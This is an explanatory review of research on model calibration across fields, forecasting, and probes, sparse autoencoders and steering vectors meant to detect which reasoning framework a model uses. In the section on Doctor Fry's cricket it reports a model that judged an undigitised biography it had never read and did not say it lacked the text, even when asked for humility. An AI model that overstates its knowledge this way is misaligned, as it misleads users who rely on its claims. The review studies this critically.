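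The first of these tests is weak, because a model's training data can contain plenty of sociological vocabulary and little of the theory behind it. Social scientists may also be harsher judges. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established that a rating of 5 means the same thing in every field, and the scientists knew that the ideas came from AI. Researchers could test the idea about rival theories more directly by comparing topics within social science. If it is right, ratings should be lowest on the topics where social scientists disagree most.

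The models also tended to leave out the view that an expected effect does not exist, which can be one side of a dispute. Authors proposed such a hypothesis in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6 percent of the papers where authors proposed one, no model did. If this habit extends to other tasks, a model asked to list the positions in a debate may omit the sceptical one.

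Bao and colleagues also had models rate the hypotheses in place of scientists, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the web. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any scale. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, whereas the models gave nearly everything a score somewhat above the middle. Telling the models to use extreme scores where appropriate barely changed this.

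Scientists also differ from one another, so even a perfect judge could not reach a correlation of 1. But these differences explain only part of the weak result. When Bao and colleagues trained a small model on some of the scientists' ratings, it predicted which of two hypotheses a social scientist would rate higher 62 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the scale. The untrained models, asked to compare two hypotheses directly, were right 53 to 61 percent of the time across all fields. The ratings therefore contained a pattern that the untrained models mostly missed, which is a good reason not to replace a panel of experts with a model.

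### The same vote for different reasons

A model's agreement with most experts, or its accurate description of their dispute, doesn't reveal which framework it used. Two economists may both oppose a rent cap, one because it would reduce the supply of flats and the other because it would favour current tenants over newcomers. A model that agrees with them could be relying on either argument, or on one that both would reject. Similarly, a model could correctly report that historians disagree about when a custom died out, then explain its disappearance with a cost-benefit calculation that neither side accepts.

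*Silicon Experts* could not have detected unwarranted carry-over, because the prompt told the models to answer as economists, and economic reasoning belongs in economics. The reference statements also represented positions rather than frameworks, so two statements for the same answer could rest on quite different theories. The scientists' ratings of hypotheses are more useful for testing carry-over, because a social scientist may have rated an idea low for borrowing the wrong framework. Coders could label the framework behind each social-science hypothesis and check whether hypotheses with borrowed frameworks received lower ratings.

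A fuller comparison with a panel of historians would have the model answer a disputed question and also predict what percentage of the historians chose each answer. Researchers could measure the model's knowledge of the dispute by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real percentages, so that 0 is a perfect prediction. If historians split 45, 35 and 20 percent and the model predicts 70, 20 and 10, the error is (25 + 15 + 10) / 2 = 25 points. Researchers would also need the historians' ratings of each framework, because a model could predict the split to within a few points and still base its own answer on a framework that 18 of 20 historians reject.

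## Does a model's confidence fall where it knows less?

The comparison with economists tested whether models' confidence reflects disagreement among experts. For questions with an accepted answer, the relevant test is whether a model is less confident in fields it knows poorly. If it is, readers would at least have some warning before relying on a bad explanation.

### Three measures

Researchers measure calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right:

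ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The *Brier score* compares confidence with the outcome of each answer, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

An answer with 90 percent confidence contributes 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

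*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. Researchers match every right answer with every wrong one and count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUROC of 1 means a model is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, while 0.5 means its confidence separates the two no better than chance.

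### One confidence, two fields

Suppose a model answers 100 physics questions and 100 sociology questions and states 80 percent confidence in every answer. It gets 80 of the physics questions right but only 50 of the sociology questions.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Sociology | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
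| Both fields together | 65% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The model is 30 points overconfident in sociology, but only 15 points overconfident across both fields combined. If the test had 900 physics questions and 100 sociology questions, the combined figure would be 3 points, and the problem in sociology would be easy to miss.

Pooling can also make a model look better at discrimination than it is. Suppose it gives 80 percent confidence to every physics answer and 50 percent to every sociology answer. It is now well calibrated in both fields, but within each field its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUROC for all 200 questions is still 0.66, because the physics answers have higher confidence and are more often right. Researchers therefore need to report each measure separately for each field.

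### Confidence on harder questions

In experiments published in 2008, Moore and Healy found that participants underestimated their scores on easy quizzes and overestimated them on hard ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, using multiple-choice science questions at three levels. The table shows GPT-4o's results when it gave an answer and its confidence together.

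| | High school | College | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics: accuracy | 72% | 67% | 43% |
| Physics: ECE | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Chemistry: accuracy | 79% | 59% | 35% |
| Chemistry: ECE | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Biology: accuracy | 95% | 96% | 69% |
| Biology: ECE | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 29 points while its average confidence fell only from about 93 to 87 percent, assuming all of the error in physics was overconfidence. Xu and colleagues found that the models, like people, were too confident on hard questions, but that their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. The comparison with people is loose because the original quiz questions were not available, so the models answered different ones. All three models also date from 2024.

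The models were better calibrated on hard questions when they read ten questions and estimated how many they could answer, without answering any. GPT-4o's ECE on expert questions fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, and its confidence followed difficulty more closely. The other two models mostly became less confident about everything, which worsened their calibration on easy questions. Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE in college biology rose from 0.04 to 0.17.

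The models also gave higher confidence when the prompt assigned them the role of an "expert" rather than a "layman", though their accuracy was similar. The economics study asked every model to answer as an expert economist, which may have raised the confidence it recorded.

### Why discrimination can survive

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) later reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They tested five models on general questions that invite common misconceptions, questions from many academic subjects, and medical entrance exam questions. They reported that accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised, while discrimination stayed about the same.

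They measured confidence in several ways. In the simplest, a model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is right. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to "yes". Each cell below gives accuracy, then AUROC, for this method.

| | General questions | Academic subjects | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65%, 0.71 | 56%, 0.62 | 42%, 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60%, 0.51 | 60%, 0.51 | 40%, 0.50 |
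| Qwen3.5 9B | 61%, 0.73 | 48%, 0.66 | 31%, 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48%, 0.71 | 38%, 0.67 | 19%, 0.67 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 36%, 0.57 | 35%, 0.67 | 20%, 0.65 |

Kapikiran and colleagues based their conclusion on whichever method worked best for each model and set of questions, which gave AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.74. Because the best method was chosen afterwards, these figures are higher than a user could expect. With the single method in the table, GPT-OSS never did better than chance. Three of the other four models had slightly lower AUROCs on medical questions than on general ones, but these changes were small compared with the fall in accuracy.

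This result and Xu and colleagues' result can both be right because one concerns discrimination and the other calibration. Suppose the model in the earlier example gives 90 percent confidence to half of its answers in each field and 70 percent to the rest.

| | Right at 90% confidence | Right at 70% confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80% | 0 | 0.66 |
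| Sociology | 33 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.66 |

The model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both fields, but it is 30 percentage points too high in sociology. A reader could use it to decide which sociology answers to check first, but couldn't expect nine in ten of the answers given with 90 percent confidence to be right. Subtracting 30 points from the model's confidence in every sociology answer would cut the ECE to 0.06 and leave the AUROC unchanged. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove more generally, in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, that adjusting confidence without changing how the answers rank cannot change the AUROC.

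The two studies also used different models and measured different kinds of confidence. The probability a model assigns to "yes" can differ from the confidence it states to a user, so Kapikiran and colleagues' result may not hold for stated confidence.

### Before and after solving a problem

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) measured both calibration and discrimination using stated confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first estimated their chance of solving each problem, with instructions not to start on it. They then answered it and estimated the chance that their answer was right. The problems included 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions, 400 logic puzzles and 201 questions about local events, which native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote from Marathi news reports.

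| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4: mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4: logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| GPT-5.4: local Marathi questions | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
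| Claude Sonnet 4.6: logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: local Marathi questions | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

Before Claude tried the mathematics problems, its confidence did not predict which ones it would get right. Afterwards, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. In logic, however, Claude's calibration got worse after it tried the puzzles. Kale suggests that writing out a long argument can create false certainty. Kale also limited answers to 450 tokens (words or word fragments), which may have cut some solutions short, so models with more room might give different results in mathematics and logic.

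The Marathi questions test more directly whether confidence falls where a model knows less. Translating the other questions into Marathi barely affected calibration, raising the ECE by at most 0.051. Before answering, GPT-5.4's ECE was more than twice as high on the local questions as on English trivia, and Claude's was more than five times as high. Language alone therefore can't explain the higher ECE. Missing local knowledge is a likely cause, but Kale notes that the local questions also differed from the trivia in other ways.

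Marking errors can also distort results like these, because a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 questions from the same trivia collection and found AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.956, far above Kale's figures. They had checked every apparent mistake by hand and found that automatic marking had rejected three of Claude's right answers and four of DeepSeek's. Kale relied on automatic matching for the English trivia, which may account for some of the difference, though the models differed too. Meyer and colleagues' figures are rough, because each model made fewer than ten mistakes.

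They also found that rewording the request for confidence changed the scores by 4 to 8 points on average, even though the answers stayed the same. A comparison between fields should therefore use the same wording in each.

### Hard for this model, or for every model?

A model may report low confidence on a hard question only because it has learned which questions language models usually get wrong, so low confidence doesn't show that it can assess its own knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this with 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model said yes or no to whether it could answer a question, and then tried to answer it.

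The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. When one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't, the first was hardly more likely to do better. This small advantage disappeared once Moran and Whiting adjusted for differences in the models' overall accuracy. A model's judgement of whether it could answer predicted other models' performance about as well as its own.

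A model whose confidence depends only on how hard a question is for models in general might be suitably cautious about a question that every model finds hard, but miss a gap of its own. If its training text included little sociology, for example, it could be as confident about sociology as a model that had learned the subject well. A good AUROC would not rule this out. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated answers to 100,000 questions, and a rule based only on each question's difficulty, ignoring the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.83.

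A model that is 60 percent sure and one that is 95 percent sure may both say yes, so numerical confidence might reveal more self-knowledge than yes-or-no replies. Moran and Whiting found that models trained to reason at length were trying to solve mathematics problems when asked whether they could, which would explain why mathematics first looked like an exception. Claude's improvement in Kale's test fits this explanation, because attempting a solution gives a model information that the question alone does not.

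### Familiar tasks

A model could also be overconfident because it has memorised problems of a certain kind. Kale and Nadadur (2025) tested this in *Mirage of Mastery* by having four models write tasks that the models judged they could do, 34 in each of four fields. The researchers then altered each task three times by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15 percent. The models had to either complete each altered task or reject it as beyond their ability. The study's main score is the average share of altered tasks that a model rejected.

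| | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 66% | 84% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 88% | 64% | 79% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 96% | 42% | 55% | 40% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 31% | 37% | 42% | 46% |

Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models accepted the original tasks based on memory rather than ability. Models that could do those tasks should also have accepted slightly different versions.

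The figures show that the models' judgements were unstable, but the evidence that memorisation was the cause is weak. The study had no comparison group of tasks that the models could not have memorised. Swapping terms and changing numbers may also have made some tasks confusing or impossible, in which case rejecting them was reasonable. The researchers checked only a tenth of the tasks by hand.

Two of the study's figures also contradict each other. A second score compares a model's verdicts on an original task and its three altered versions in pairs, and gives the share of pairs that disagree. Mistral Large accepted every original in science, so if it rejected 96 percent of the altered tasks, at least 48 percent of the pairs must disagree, but the study reports 34 percent.

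The models are old, and a judgment about whether a task is feasible, like the difficulty ratings in the GERB study, does not measure confidence in a particular answer.

### Can a correction from one field work in another?

Developers can correct a model's confidence after it has answered. One common method, temperature scaling, changes the odds that an answer is right:

corrected odds = original odds^(1/T)

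With T = 2, the corrected odds are the square root of the original odds, so 80 percent confidence (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 67 percent (2 to 1). Developers choose the T that works best on questions with known answers. *Platt scaling* also multiplies all the odds by a constant, so it can raise or lower a model's confidence on every question.

A correction fitted in one field may not work in another. In the physics and sociology example, the model needs no correction in physics, so a correction fitted there would leave it 30 points overconfident in sociology.

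Afrin and Shihab tested such transfers between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, general knowledge and summarising. The models acted as judges, stating the probability that another model's answer was right. The table covers eight small judges and 448 transfers. A negative change is an improvement.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
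| Platt scaling from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from all the other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling from 16 marked answers in the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

These improvements look large partly because the judges started badly. Their average Brier score was 0.414, whereas always assigning 50 percent would score 0.25. Temperature scaling, with a temperature fitted on one other task, lowered the average to about 0.267, which is still worse than always assigning 50 percent.

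Models that were better judges gained less from corrections fitted to another task. For four larger models, Platt scaling fitted to another task made results worse in 55 percent of transfers. It also raised the average Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading commercial model in the study, by 0.052, where a higher score is worse. Fitting the same method to 16 marked answers from the new task lowered Claude's average score by 0.052 and never made it worse. Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single transfer.

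A correction to a model's confidence may not carry over from one field to another, even if the model is about equally accurate in both. Afrin and Shihab give the example of a judge whose confidence is 25 percent for half of its answers and 75 percent for the other half. In one field, 25 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second are right, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. In another field, 75 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second are right. The judge's accuracy is still 50 percent, but its confidence is now off by 50 points. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration in a new field from unmarked questions alone, unless it makes assumptions about how the fields are related. Researchers who want to correct a model's confidence about history would therefore do well to have historians mark some of its answers.

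Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, had more success reusing corrections fitted on other data. Their method rewrites a model's answer with phrases such as "probably" so that it conveys the right level of confidence. When they fitted the correction on one of three question sets and applied it to the other two, average calibration error fell in every case, by 12 to 62 percent. They explain that a correction can carry over well when the model errs in the same direction on both sets. A correction that makes a model more cautious would worsen calibration in a field where the model is already too cautious.

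Training models to state their confidence more accurately has had mixed results across fields. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), the CREDO method kept its advantage when researchers transferred models between mathematics and programming. A rival method matched CREDO's expected calibration error (ECE) in programming, but not after a transfer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to predict confidence from models' internal activations and found no consistent benefit when transferring between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

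### Doctor Fry's cricket

Models can lower their confidence when a question is plainly unanswerable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including 50 whose answers they had no way to know. One was about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On these, the stronger models tended to give 25 percent confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options. They were slightly too cautious, because they guessed correctly more than 25 percent of the time.

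Over all 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a Brier score of 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. But five of the models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random with 25 percent confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

A model may be less cautious when nobody asks for a number and the question seems answerable. One tester asked GPT-5.6 Sol what it made of the description of Fry's cricketing abilities in *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of an English headmaster. The book had a print run of 2,000 and has apparently never been digitised. The model had no access to the text, but it called Winterbottom's assessment "slightly generous" and suggested reasons for the exaggeration. It gave similar answers at every level of reasoning effort and never mentioned that it hadn't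 read the book. When the tester also asked for epistemic humility and no unsubstantiated claims, the model said at one effort level that it could not see the text. At the others it mostly called its conclusions "cautious" or "tentative".

One question about one book shows that this can happen, but not how often, or whether the model does it more in some fields than in others. The question's wording also implied that the model knew the book. Readers would need a copy of the book to check the tester's verdict, because he has kept the details of Winterbottom's description private for future tests.

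More specific instructions may work better than a general request for humility. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a framework for getting medical models to express doubt and seek missing information. The framework raised one model's rate of asking appropriate clarifying questions from less than 8 percent to 97 percent, and another's from zero to about 74 percent. These results come from written cases, not real patients, and a model that asks more questions may still be overconfident when it answers.

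### Forecasting

Forecasting provides the strongest evidence that AI systems can express suitable doubt across many subjects. A forecaster gives a probability for an event, such as an election result, and scores badly when confidently wrong. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94 percent of the time if the teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

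*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another benchmark, which compares AI systems with people who have excellent forecasting records.

The tie came from combining the forecasts of a selected group of Metaculus bots, so it doesn't show how well a single chatbot would do. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and professionals had the four highest individual scores.

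A total score also has the same weakness as the pooled figures for physics and sociology, because a team could forecast elections well and scientific results badly and still score well overall. Forecasters eventually learn what happened and can use the results to correct their methods, but no future event will show why Washington outlawed tipping in 1909, so a model's confidence in its explanation has to be checked against historians' judgement.

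## Can a probe show which framework a model is using?

Historians can judge the explanation a model writes, but that explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers can instead use a probe to look for signs of a framework in the model's activations.

### Training a probe

To train a probe for economic reasoning, researchers would take four steps:

1. Collect several hundred explanations of laws and customs, half of them economic and half historical, and label each one.
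2. Run each explanation through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, h.
3. Choose a weight for each number in the list, w, and a constant, b, so that the formula below gives high probabilities for the economic explanations and low ones for the rest.
4. Test the probe on explanations that they left out of the training.

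The formula is

probability that the explanation is economic = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and b is −0.5. The sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability is 82 percent. A probe of this kind is *linear*, because it only adds up weighted activations. Researchers prefer linear probes because a more complex classifier might work out the property for itself from information that the model never combined.

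An accurate probe may be detecting mentions of prices rather than an economic framework, since economic explanations tend to mention prices. Accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. If a question mentions prices, the activations will reflect that whether the model gives an economic answer or a historical one.

### Probes for five moral theories

Two studies from March 2026 come closest to testing frameworks this way, though both concern moral theories. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) compared probes for five theories. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tracked theories across the steps of a model's reasoning.

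Xu and colleagues tested six open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, all much older than today's leading models. They trained each probe to predict the right answers in one part of ETHICS, a benchmark with separate parts for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. The virtue probe, for example, predicted whether a described behaviour shows a certain trait. No probe predicted which theory the model was using, so the name "deontology probe" is slightly misleading.

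In Llama 3.3 70B, probe accuracy reached 95 percent on the virtue questions and 84 percent on the utilitarian ones. Xu and colleagues then tried each probe on the other four parts. The deontology probe got 67 percent of the virtue questions right, and the commonsense probe got 51 percent of the justice questions right, about chance. They conclude that the models do not represent ethics as a single scale from good to bad, because a probe that read such a scale should have worked about equally well on every part.

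Xu and colleagues also call the theories entangled, because the probes stayed highly confident on other theories' questions even when they were often wrong. They take this as a sign that the theories share features in the activations. However, a linear probe can give extreme probabilities for any unfamiliar activations. The five parts also ask differently worded questions, so a probe could fail on a new part because of its format. The deontology probe's 67 percent may also be less impressive than it looks. In the virtue questions that Huang and colleagues drew from ETHICS, 88 percent had the same answer. If Xu and colleagues' test set was similarly lopsided, always giving that answer would have scored higher than the probe.

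Xu and colleagues also measured conflict between the deontology and utilitarianism probes:

conflict = difference between the two probabilities × the lower of the two confidences

A probe's confidence is twice the distance of its probability from 0.5. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.2, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In three models that answered each question ten times, choices tended to be less consistent on questions with higher conflict (correlations of 0.29 to 0.36), but the difficulty of the questions could cause both.

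The strongest warnings come from checks that Xu and colleagues ran after submitting their paper. When they reworded the questions without changing their meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones. When they steered models along the probes' directions, the models changed how often they preferred option A to option B, but their moral accuracy did not improve. The probes had therefore learned partly from the benchmark's wording, and there was no sign that the models relied on what the probes detected.

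### From one step to the next

Huang and colleagues trained probes that do predict a moral theory. They had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B work through 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps, from identifying the issue to reaching a judgement. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five theories, whereas MoralLens had labelled single reasons. A step might get 40 points for deontology, 30 for utilitarianism, 20 for virtue ethics and 10 for contractualism, which asks what principles nobody could reasonably reject.

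The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 percent of the time, and only 16 to 18 percent of answers kept the same theory throughout. Switching may help, since requiring a single theory lowered accuracy from 60.8 to 53.4 percent in a separate experiment with six OpenAI models.

The probes used the activations at the end of each step in the two open models, Llama and Qwen. They computed a score for each theory and converted the five scores into shares that add up to 1. Huang and colleagues measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

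divergence = sum of labelled share × ln(labelled share / predicted share) over the five theories

A perfect prediction scores 0.

| Prediction | Divergence in Llama | Divergence in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same model | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Average shares for that step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe trained on the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Equal shares for all five theories | 0.199 | 0.189 |

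The probes did better than the average for each step, by 22 percent in Llama and 17 percent in Qwen. They picked the leading theory 43 percent of the time at the first step, and 63 percent (Llama) or 67 percent (Qwen) at the last. But the probes were applied to activations taken after the model had written the step, and the labels came from a model given the same text. A probe could therefore do well by picking up words such as "duty" and "consequences". A stricter baseline would be a classifier given only the text.

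Moving a probe from Llama to Qwen raised its error by 32.5 percent, and moving one from Qwen to Llama raised it by 47.6 percent. The moved probes predicted less accurately than simply using the average shares for each step. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models represent moral theories mostly in their own ways. A simpler explanation is that the thousandth number in Llama's activations has no particular connection with the thousandth in Qwen's, so the two models could represent a theory in much the same way but arrange the numbers differently. Either way, researchers would have to train a new probe for each model.

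Huang and colleagues got mixed results when they steered models along a direction that separated steady answers, which kept to one theory, from answers that switched theories. Before steering, steady answers were more accurate than switching ones by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. With steering, the gap widened to 4.0 points in Qwen, but in Llama steady answers became 0.2 points less accurate than switching ones. Only the steered models ran in a compressed form, which could account for some of the change. Neither result shows that steering made a model adopt a particular theory.

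### Features that respond to words

A probe detects only the property that researchers train it to detect. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that instead breaks activations down into thousands of candidate features without any labels. It does this in two stages:

features = encoder weights · activations + constants, with negative values set to 0

reconstruction = decoder weights · features + constants

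Training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the features

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original activations. The second pushes most features to zero, so a few active features have to describe each list of activations. A larger λ strengthens this push. Other versions set a fixed limit on the number of active features. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, trained one with 65,536 features, of which only 20 could be active at once. Researchers then name each feature after the kind of text that activates it most strongly.

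A feature's name can be wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. They took the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data. For each candidate, they inserted a few of the words that activated it most, often just three, into unrelated web text. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 percent of the candidates became significantly more active, though some of these increases were small. In the three main models, 23 to 66 percent of candidates showed a large increase. A feature that seems to represent a model checking its work, for example, may respond to little more than the word "wait".

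Ma and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. It wrote passages that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. It succeeded so consistently that none of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict, since a feature could track reasoning most of the time and still fail. Ma and colleagues also tested features one at a time, so their results do not rule out that a model represents reasoning through many features together.

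They also amplified three features in one model, and accuracy never improved. Amplifying one of them lowered the score on graduate science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. This shows that the feature can affect answers, but pushing a model just as hard in many other directions might disrupt it just as badly.

A feature or probe named "economics" may likewise detect only words such as "incentive" and "price". *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to identify the economic concepts behind a model's forecasts and to strengthen or weaken them. But detecting a concept such as inflation does not show that the model is using an economic reasoning template, since a historian can write about inflation without explaining anyone's behaviour by costs and benefits.

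### Can a probe get past the wording?

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that distinguished three kinds of reasoning task in Qwen3 14B with 100 percent accuracy. The tasks required applying rules, generalising from cases or choosing the best explanation. Sahoo and colleagues then removed whatever they could predict in the activations from a question's source, its number of options and the length of the answer. Accuracy fell to chance, and they conclude that the probe had detected only format. But each kind of task came from its own source, so removing information about the source inevitably removed the differences between kinds of reasoning too. This common design therefore can't separate format from reasoning, and the activations may still contain information about reasoning.

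*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) avoided that problem by asking about the same scenarios in two ways. One question gave a social rule and asked whether the action was acceptable, and the other asked the reader to consider the outcomes. A probe in Qwen2.5 7B distinguished the two kinds of question perfectly when the wording was familiar. On 32 newly worded questions, it got 19 right (59 percent), while a simple keyword search got 75 percent. Random guessing would do at least as well as the probe nearly one time in five.

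Steering along the probe's direction still changed the model's judgements substantially, and more than random directions did. A direction can therefore influence a model even if researchers can't say exactly what it represents. The two questions differ only in how they ask for a judgement, and Shi avoids claiming that the model adopts a moral theory.

The best evidence that probes can detect more than vocabulary comes from mathematics. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) labelled passages in models' solutions with eight operations, such as recalling a formula, splitting up a problem or doing arithmetic. In Qwen3 8B, a probe distinguished the operations with an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for the best classifier that used only word counts. The probe still reached 0.92 on passages containing words typical of a different operation.

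Word counts ignore word order, so some of the probe's advantage over them may come from phrasing. GPT-5's labels were also imperfect, matching the majority of human annotators on only 76 percent of a sample. Recalling a formula is also a much smaller step than applying a reasoning template. An economist and a historian both recall facts and split up problems, so a probe for these operations could not tell their explanations apart.

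### Steering towards a theory

Steering studies have the same problem with vocabulary. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report moving three models between utilitarian and deontological reasoning. But their main measures depend on which theory the answer names, so a model could score well by labeling an unchanged argument utilitarian.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, used a stricter test. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied Kantian reasoning and how far it applied utilitarian reasoning, and gave no credit for merely naming the theory. They built a steering vector for each theory by subtracting a model's activations under a neutral instruction from its activations under an instruction to apply that theory. Then they compared each vector's effect on the scores with its rival's. If both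 vectors raised the utilitarian score from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, the utilitarian vector's effect would not be specific to utilitarian reasoning.

The real vectors were almost that interchangeable. In three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, switching between the two written instructions changed a theory's score by 0.74 to 0.98 on average, while switching between the two vectors changed it by at most about 0.05.

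Each vector is the sum of a part that both share and a part that is specific to one theory:

Kantian vector = shared part + specific part

utilitarian vector = shared part − specific part

The specific part made up only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of asking a model to apply an unnamed ethical theory. When Xu and Sun strengthened the specific part and used it alone, they recovered 25 to 40 percent of the effect of a written instruction without much loss of quality. A vector built from two contrasting prompts, like the one Cook and colleagues used to change models' offers, also cancels out whatever the prompts share.

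The test covered only 32 situations, and the two model judges' Kantian scores agreed only weakly, though both judges' scores showed that the vectors failed to separate the theories. Xu and Sun also compared vectors for instructions to take an economic and a legal perspective. These vectors also had a large part in common, which closely resembled the part shared by the moral theories' vectors. An "economics" vector could therefore largely represent a request to sound like an expert of some kind. Xu and Sun did not test how the economic and legal vectors would change a model's answers.

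### An experiment for economic, Bayesian and evolutionary templates

To find out whether a probe detects a template or its vocabulary, researchers need texts in which the two come apart. These invented examples show how:

| Template | Its vocabulary, but other reasoning | Its reasoning, but other vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Whatever the price or benefit, the noble gave the land because custom required it. | The noble gave the land because he wanted the monks' prayers more than he wanted the land. |
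| Bayesian | However high the probability of guilt, the juror must acquit because the police broke the law. | Almost anyone could have done it, but an innocent man would hardly ever leave that print, so he is now a much stronger suspect. |
| Evolutionary | People share food to honour their ancestors, whose survival they celebrate. | Generous people had more children who lived, and the children took after them. |

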